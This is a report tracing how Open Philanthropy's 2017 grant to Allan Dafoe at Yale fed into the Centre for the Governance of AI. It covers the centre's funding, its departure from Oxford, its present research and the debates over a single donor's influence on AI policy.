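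The median respondent gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. The experts surveyed in 2016 had put the chance at 10% by 2025, but the public survey used an easier definition, which required machines only to beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks. The public's answer looks less naive now than it did at the time, given that *AI 2027* depicts machines passing a harder test by the end of 2027. More Americans expected such machines to be bad or extremely bad for humanity (34%) than good or extremely good (26%).

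Americans seem to have become warier of AI since Zhang and Dafoe's survey. In a poll for *The Economist* in May and June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 1% too slowly. Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask that question, so comparing the two polls can't show how much opinion has changed.

Zhang and Dafoe named two funders, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures. Good Ventures lists the Yale gifts among its own grants, so part of that $299,320 may have helped pay for the survey. The fieldwork took place eleven months after the award, and Zhang was a Yale student who spent 2017–2018 at Nuffield College, Oxford. But Good Ventures is also Open Philanthropy's main funder, and Open Philanthropy recommended a further £323,646 to Oxford for the same line of work. Zhang and Dafoe didn't say which grant they meant.

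### Evidence to the Lords, China's AI strategy and a syllabus

The evidence that Dafoe and Brundage submitted to the House of Lords committee on behalf of FHI fits the grant's dates better. Along with the research agenda, it is probably the work most likely to have used the Yale money, because Dafoe spent his own time on it at the start of his year in Oxford.

The evidence linking the grant to two pieces by Dafoe's colleagues is much weaker. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* appeared in March 2018, according to Creighton's *Governing AI* (2018). Ding compared China's AI strategy with its earlier plans for science and technology and built an index of countries' AI potential. Remco Zwetsloot wrote a syllabus on AI and international security for newcomers and for people who knew only one of the two subjects. GovAI describes both pieces in its report on 2018 but doesn't mention who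 funded them.

Even a study's connection with Yale wouldn't show that the 2017 grant funded it. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) describes a separate grant of $276,000 for research that included Chinese AI policy, and gives Dafoe's affiliation as Yale. Creighton notes that the institute's grants for AI safety research drew on donations from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, so some of Open Philanthropy's money may also have reached the group through the institute.

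### The two research assistants

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures named the two full-time assistants, which makes the money harder to trace. Dafoe did advertise online for assistants, under the title *Paid research assistant position focusing on artificial intelligence and existential risk*. The work was to include questions of grand strategy, a review of what social scientists could usefully study, and institution building.

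Zhang and Dafoe credited two research assistants, Will Marks and Catherine Peng, on their report about public opinion. They are the closest match for the full-time assistants funded by the grant, but Zhang and Dafoe didn't say whether the two worked full time or who paid them. Zhang is unlikely to have been one of the grant's assistants because she was studying for a doctorate. The grant's assistants therefore remain unidentified, as does any work they contributed to other people's publications.

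### Why GovAI's list of publications overstates the grant

GovAI described ten pieces of research in its report on 2018, but the list is a poor measure of what Open Philanthropy's grant produced. Dafoe was an author of only five of them, including the expert survey and *Policy Desiderata*, both of which GovAI could list under 2018 because academic publishing is slow.

A third is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on security threats that Brundage led. He and his co-authors built on a workshop held before the award, but finished writing during Dafoe's year in Oxford. The remaining two are the offense-defense paper, for which Garfinkel and Dafoe credited another funder, and the research agenda, which has no funding statement.

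The other five include Bostrom's paper on whether some future invention could devastate civilisation by default, and an article on existential risk that Matthijs Maas wrote with two scholars from the University of Copenhagen. Dafoe's assistants may have helped with some of these, but it seems more likely that GovAI was reporting everything its members and affiliates had done, whoever paid for it. In the same report, it thanked the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute as well as Open Philanthropy.

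The list also omits the 2017 evidence to the Lords and the months Dafoe spent organising a team in Oxford, which produced no publication of their own. The gifts probably paid for both.

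## From a Yale professor's project to an independent centre

Before the end of 2017, the team that Dafoe was organising in Oxford became a formal programme of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In its fourth-quarter update, FHI (2018) announced the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. They planned to follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but to focus mainly on more advanced future systems.

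Open Philanthropy's general support for FHI in 2017 also helped to fund the programme's launch, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. The Yale gifts were equal to about 15% of that grant.

GovAI and FHI date the programme's start differently. GovAI's executive director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in the opening note of its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that GovAI began ten years earlier, meaning 2016, when Dafoe and Flynn started the Global Politics of AI Research Group. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's long-serving researchers, gives 2017, when Dafoe joined FHI to set up the programme. GovAI is apparently counting from the research group, and FHI from the formal launch. Between the two, Dafoe was helping to build an "AI Politics and Policy Group" at FHI, according to the host who introduced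 his 2017 talk in Boston (EA Forum transcript).

Open Philanthropy therefore made the Yale gifts about a year after the earlier of GovAI's two founding dates and a few months before the later one. The earlier date seems the better guide to GovAI's origins, since Dafoe and Flynn were already working together on the subject.

By the end of 2018, GovAI had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, some of whom came to Oxford from Yale and ETH Zurich. It had also hired Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung to manage projects and begun calling itself the Center for the Governance of AI to signal its growth. Two years later, GovAI reported nine researchers, plus 21 affiliates and collaborators. It eventually became the largest team at FHI, which had about 40 staff at its peak, according to Sandberg.

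Dafoe's year away from Yale became a permanent move. In May 2018 Wiblin and Harris introduced him as a senior research fellow at Oxford, and by the end of 2020 he was also an associate professor there.

### Leaving the university

GovAI left Oxford in 2021. According to Sandberg, it left to escape restrictions imposed by the administrators of the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI. FHI liked to move fast, while the faculty had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. From 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising at FHI.

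Getting one small grant into FHI's account took reading and writing 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it. An FHI administrator jokingly named this amount of work an "Oxford".

A hiring freeze would be a strong reason for any growing team to leave, and what happened to FHI suggests GovAI was right to do so. FHI lost its lead researchers and most of its promising junior ones. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of those who remained, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg acknowledges that his history is not impartial, and the faculty would presumably give a different account.

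GovAI seems to have become independent in stages. It left Oxford in 2021 but described 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation, and its first audit covered its accounts for 2024. Another charity most likely handled its legal and financial affairs in the meantime.

Research on AI governance has continued at Oxford. Open Philanthropy has since granted the university $5,423,018 for a separate Oxford AI Governance Initiative. Toby Ord, a philosopher who used to work at FHI, is a senior researcher at the initiative and sits on GovAI's board.

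### The money after July 2017

In 2018 Open Philanthropy made a second gift for Dafoe's research, this time to Oxford. Its much larger award to FHI that year also covered biosecurity and other work. The Future of Life Institute gave Dafoe a grant for work on Chinese AI research and policy, relations between governments and AI companies, ways to verify agreements, and the properties of AI systems that matter to states. Open Philanthropy funded GovAI directly from 2020 and had made it ten grants by February 2025. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records another grant.

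| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Yale, for Dafoe | $299,320 | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | Oxford, for Dafoe | £323,646 ($429,770) | 2018 |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI, for all its main fields | Up to £13.3 million ($12,250,810 committed) | 2018 |
| Future of Life Institute | Dafoe's programme | $276,000 | By the end of 2018 |
| Open Philanthropy | GovAI (ten grants) | $12,994,152 | 2020 to February 2025 |
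| Open Philanthropy | GovAI | $2,800,000 | June 2025 |

The Yale gifts make up about 1% of the total if the FHI award is counted at the dollar amount committed, and 1.8% without it. Leaving the award out is arguably fairer, because Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy guessed that less than 35% of it supported AI governance. Sandberg also reports that a large part went unspent, because the faculty lacked the administrative capacity to hire people and then stopped hiring. The donors had committed £6 million up front and earmarked the rest for recruiting staff, according to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018).

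The Yale grant is slightly less than 1.8% of everything the group has received, because that figure leaves out GovAI's other donors, and Good Ventures refers to another grant in May 2025 without giving the amount. The grant was a much larger share at the start, about 30% of the total from the three grants made specifically for Dafoe's programme in 2017 and 2018. At GovAI's 2025 rate of spending, the same sum would last about nine days.

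The first direct grant to GovAI was $450,000 in 2020, for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. Open Philanthropy sent it through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups. Oxford's freeze on fundraising began that year, which may explain the use of an intermediary. The next grant on Open Philanthropy's list was $2,537,600 for field-building, or funding people, institutions and networks to help a new area of research grow.

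### GovAI today

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 and its full-time staff from about 30 to 40, including people in visiting posts. In April 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London. That October it started its first fellowship in Washington, where it planned to open an office in 2026.

Training is now a large part of GovAI's work. Garfinkel counted 74 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025, although the figure in the same report's chapter on training is 81. GovAI received 18,000 applications that year, up from 9,700 in 2024. It also supported 15 research scholars, who stay for a year.

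Much of GovAI's research concerns how AI companies manage risk. Many leading companies have published safety frameworks, which set limits on how dangerous a system may become and describe how the company will stay within them. GovAI researchers studied how outsiders could check whether companies follow these frameworks. They also criticised policies that let a company relax its precautions when a competitor releases a risky model. Dafoe raised the same worry about races between labs in his research agenda.

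Another team models specific threats. Luca Righetti, a GovAI researcher, estimated how much AI might add to the risk of bioterrorism. He supposed that AI enabled another 10% of all science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply that such an epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people on average. Eleven outside experts and forecasters reached similar central estimates, but all of them were very uncertain.

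GovAI also works on American policy, the economics of AI, the design of regulation and rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. One of its studies compared the cost of a large data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found little difference in total. Anderljung helped draft the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models as a vice-chair.

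This is quite different from the project Open Philanthropy funded at Yale. Dafoe was mainly asking how great powers would treat one another, whereas GovAI now spends much of its time on companies and their regulators. But it planned to do more in 2026 on how states use AI, including for military purposes.

### Dafoe and the early members

Dafoe was still GovAI's director at the end of 2020. He has since moved to Google DeepMind. His Oxford Martin School biography still lists him as DeepMind's Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, which is probably an earlier title. It also lists him as a member of GovAI's board, but he is not among the five members listed in GovAI's report on 2025. He is also a founder and trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

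Several early members of the group now hold senior positions. Garfinkel runs GovAI, and Anderljung directs its policy and research. Jeffrey Ding is an assistant professor at George Washington University and sits on GovAI's board. By November 2025, Leung was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

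Others had left by 2020. Brundage was at OpenAI, and Flynn and Remco Zwetsloot had gone to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy largely funds. Zwetsloot later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in the US government.

### Dafoe's case for building a field

Dafoe thought that careers like these mattered more than papers. In September 2020 he published an essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, about how research in the field can do good. He argued that at some point a chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state will make an important decision about AI, and that research helps if it has by then produced something that improves the decision. That could be a written answer or a competent adviser whom the decision-maker trusts.

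Dafoe contrasted two ways of valuing research. Under the product model, the value lies in written answers to specific questions. This works well when the problem is clear, as it was for Covid-19 vaccines. Under the field-building model, most of the value comes from people learning the subject, gaining authority and contacts, and training others. He estimated that these effects account for perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research. For technical safety research, he gave the written work a larger share, but still less than half.

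His main reason was that nobody can predict the details of a future crisis well enough to write the plan in advance. He compared AI with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race. But when the United States tried to put the bomb under international control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on technical details, espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the people involved. Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists made a serious proposal possible. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped it, and in Dafoe's view Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the world, distorted it and argued for it badly.

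He also thought the field needed many kinds of experts, because people disagree about what advanced AI will be like. If a single system far more capable than people is likely to appear soon, it makes sense to concentrate on the few labs that might build it. But AI might instead change the world as electricity or the internal combustion engine did. The engine contributed to urban sprawl, new kinds of warfare and climate change, and it is hard to blame any one person or company for these. Dafoe called such dangers structural risks. Reducing them would take economists, lawyers and military specialists, among others.

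If Dafoe is right, a list of publications is a poor way to judge a small early grant. If papers make up a fifth of a typical project's value, someone who counted only the papers would undervalue the project by a factor of five. For the Yale gifts, the training of two assistants and the months Dafoe spent organising a team could matter more than anything he published. The timing supports this view, since Dafoe thought the product model would become more suitable as specific problems became clearer and more urgent, and few had done so by 2017.

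The 80% is only a guess, though, and it came from the head of an organisation that trains researchers. It is also an average for the field, so it can't be used to multiply the value of a particular grant by five. A grant that trained nobody and created no useful contacts would deserve no increase. Funders might also excuse weak research by pointing to benefits that nobody has recorded. Dafoe partly guarded against this by arguing that producing good research may still be the best way to build a field.

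Career records are one way to test the claim. GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. This is encouraging, but some would surely have found such jobs anyway, given how many people apply for the fellowship.

### One funder's influence

The benefits Dafoe lists include giving authority and prestige to people with thoughtful views on long-term risks. Critics of Open Philanthropy would object that one donor has too much say over whose views count as thoughtful.

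In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described how Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through Horizon, Zwetsloot's organisation, which Politico said Open Philanthropy had effectively created. Fortune (2023) summarised the report as revealing covert influence across Washington.

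Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on existential danger would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that it funds many people who don't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. A spokesperson for RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, said that analysts can study both kinds of risk at once. Congress may not be able to address both, however, because it may act on a technology only once before its attention moves on, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, pointed out.

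Another complaint was about openness. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where they came from. Levine answered that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing them. Zwetsloot said Horizon didn't select people for their beliefs about long-term risk or pursue particular policies. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that somewhat weakens this defence. In it, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said the programme valued ideological diversity.

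Some evidence suggests that the work Open Philanthropy supports affects policy. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. RAND told Politico that it has strict rules to stop funders from influencing its conclusions.

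GovAI depends heavily on Open Philanthropy. The three Open Philanthropy grants in 2025 with known amounts total $6.2 million, just over half of what GovAI spent that year, though some of the money may be for later years. GovAI also named the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many smaller donors as funders, so it has some protection if Open Philanthropy withdraws its support. But Open Philanthropy can shape the field without interfering with anyone's findings, by choosing researchers who already agree with it. In 2020, Muehlhauser noted that Open Philanthropy's priorities overlapped with those in Dafoe's essay but were not identical.

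Other groups have since spent heavily to push policy the other way. Politico later described a loose campaign against strict AI rules, led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes political funds of $100 million in 2025, including a network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Open Philanthropy may still dominate funding for research on extreme risks, but it would be hard to argue that it dominates AI policy in Washington.

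### Closeness to AI companies

Politico also listed links between Open Philanthropy and the companies that new rules would affect. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz replied that any profit from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. Levine said that the OpenAI grant had bought no shares and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Neither reply covered friendship, marriage or a shared outlook.

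The dispute was sharpest over licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to work on advanced AI. Raji thought it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would mainly burden those two companies and give start-ups an advantage. Politico reported that many experts rejected Levine's argument. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it.

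GovAI has its own ties to the AI industry. While directing GovAI, Dafoe wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) with seven co-authors, six of them from DeepMind, where he now works. Some of GovAI's 2025 fellows have gone to DeepMind and Anthropic, and its staff advise companies on their safety frameworks. Researchers who may want a job at a company, or who need its cooperation, have a reason to criticise it less.

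Dafoe's essay contains the partial defence that if a few labs are likely to build the most dangerous systems, it is important to help them develop a careful culture, which experts can't do without access. GovAI has also published work that companies may not welcome, including criticism of policies that allow weaker precautions when a rival takes risks. It named no AI company among its main funders for 2025. But some of its feedback to companies presumably stays private, so outsiders can't tell how critical that feedback is.
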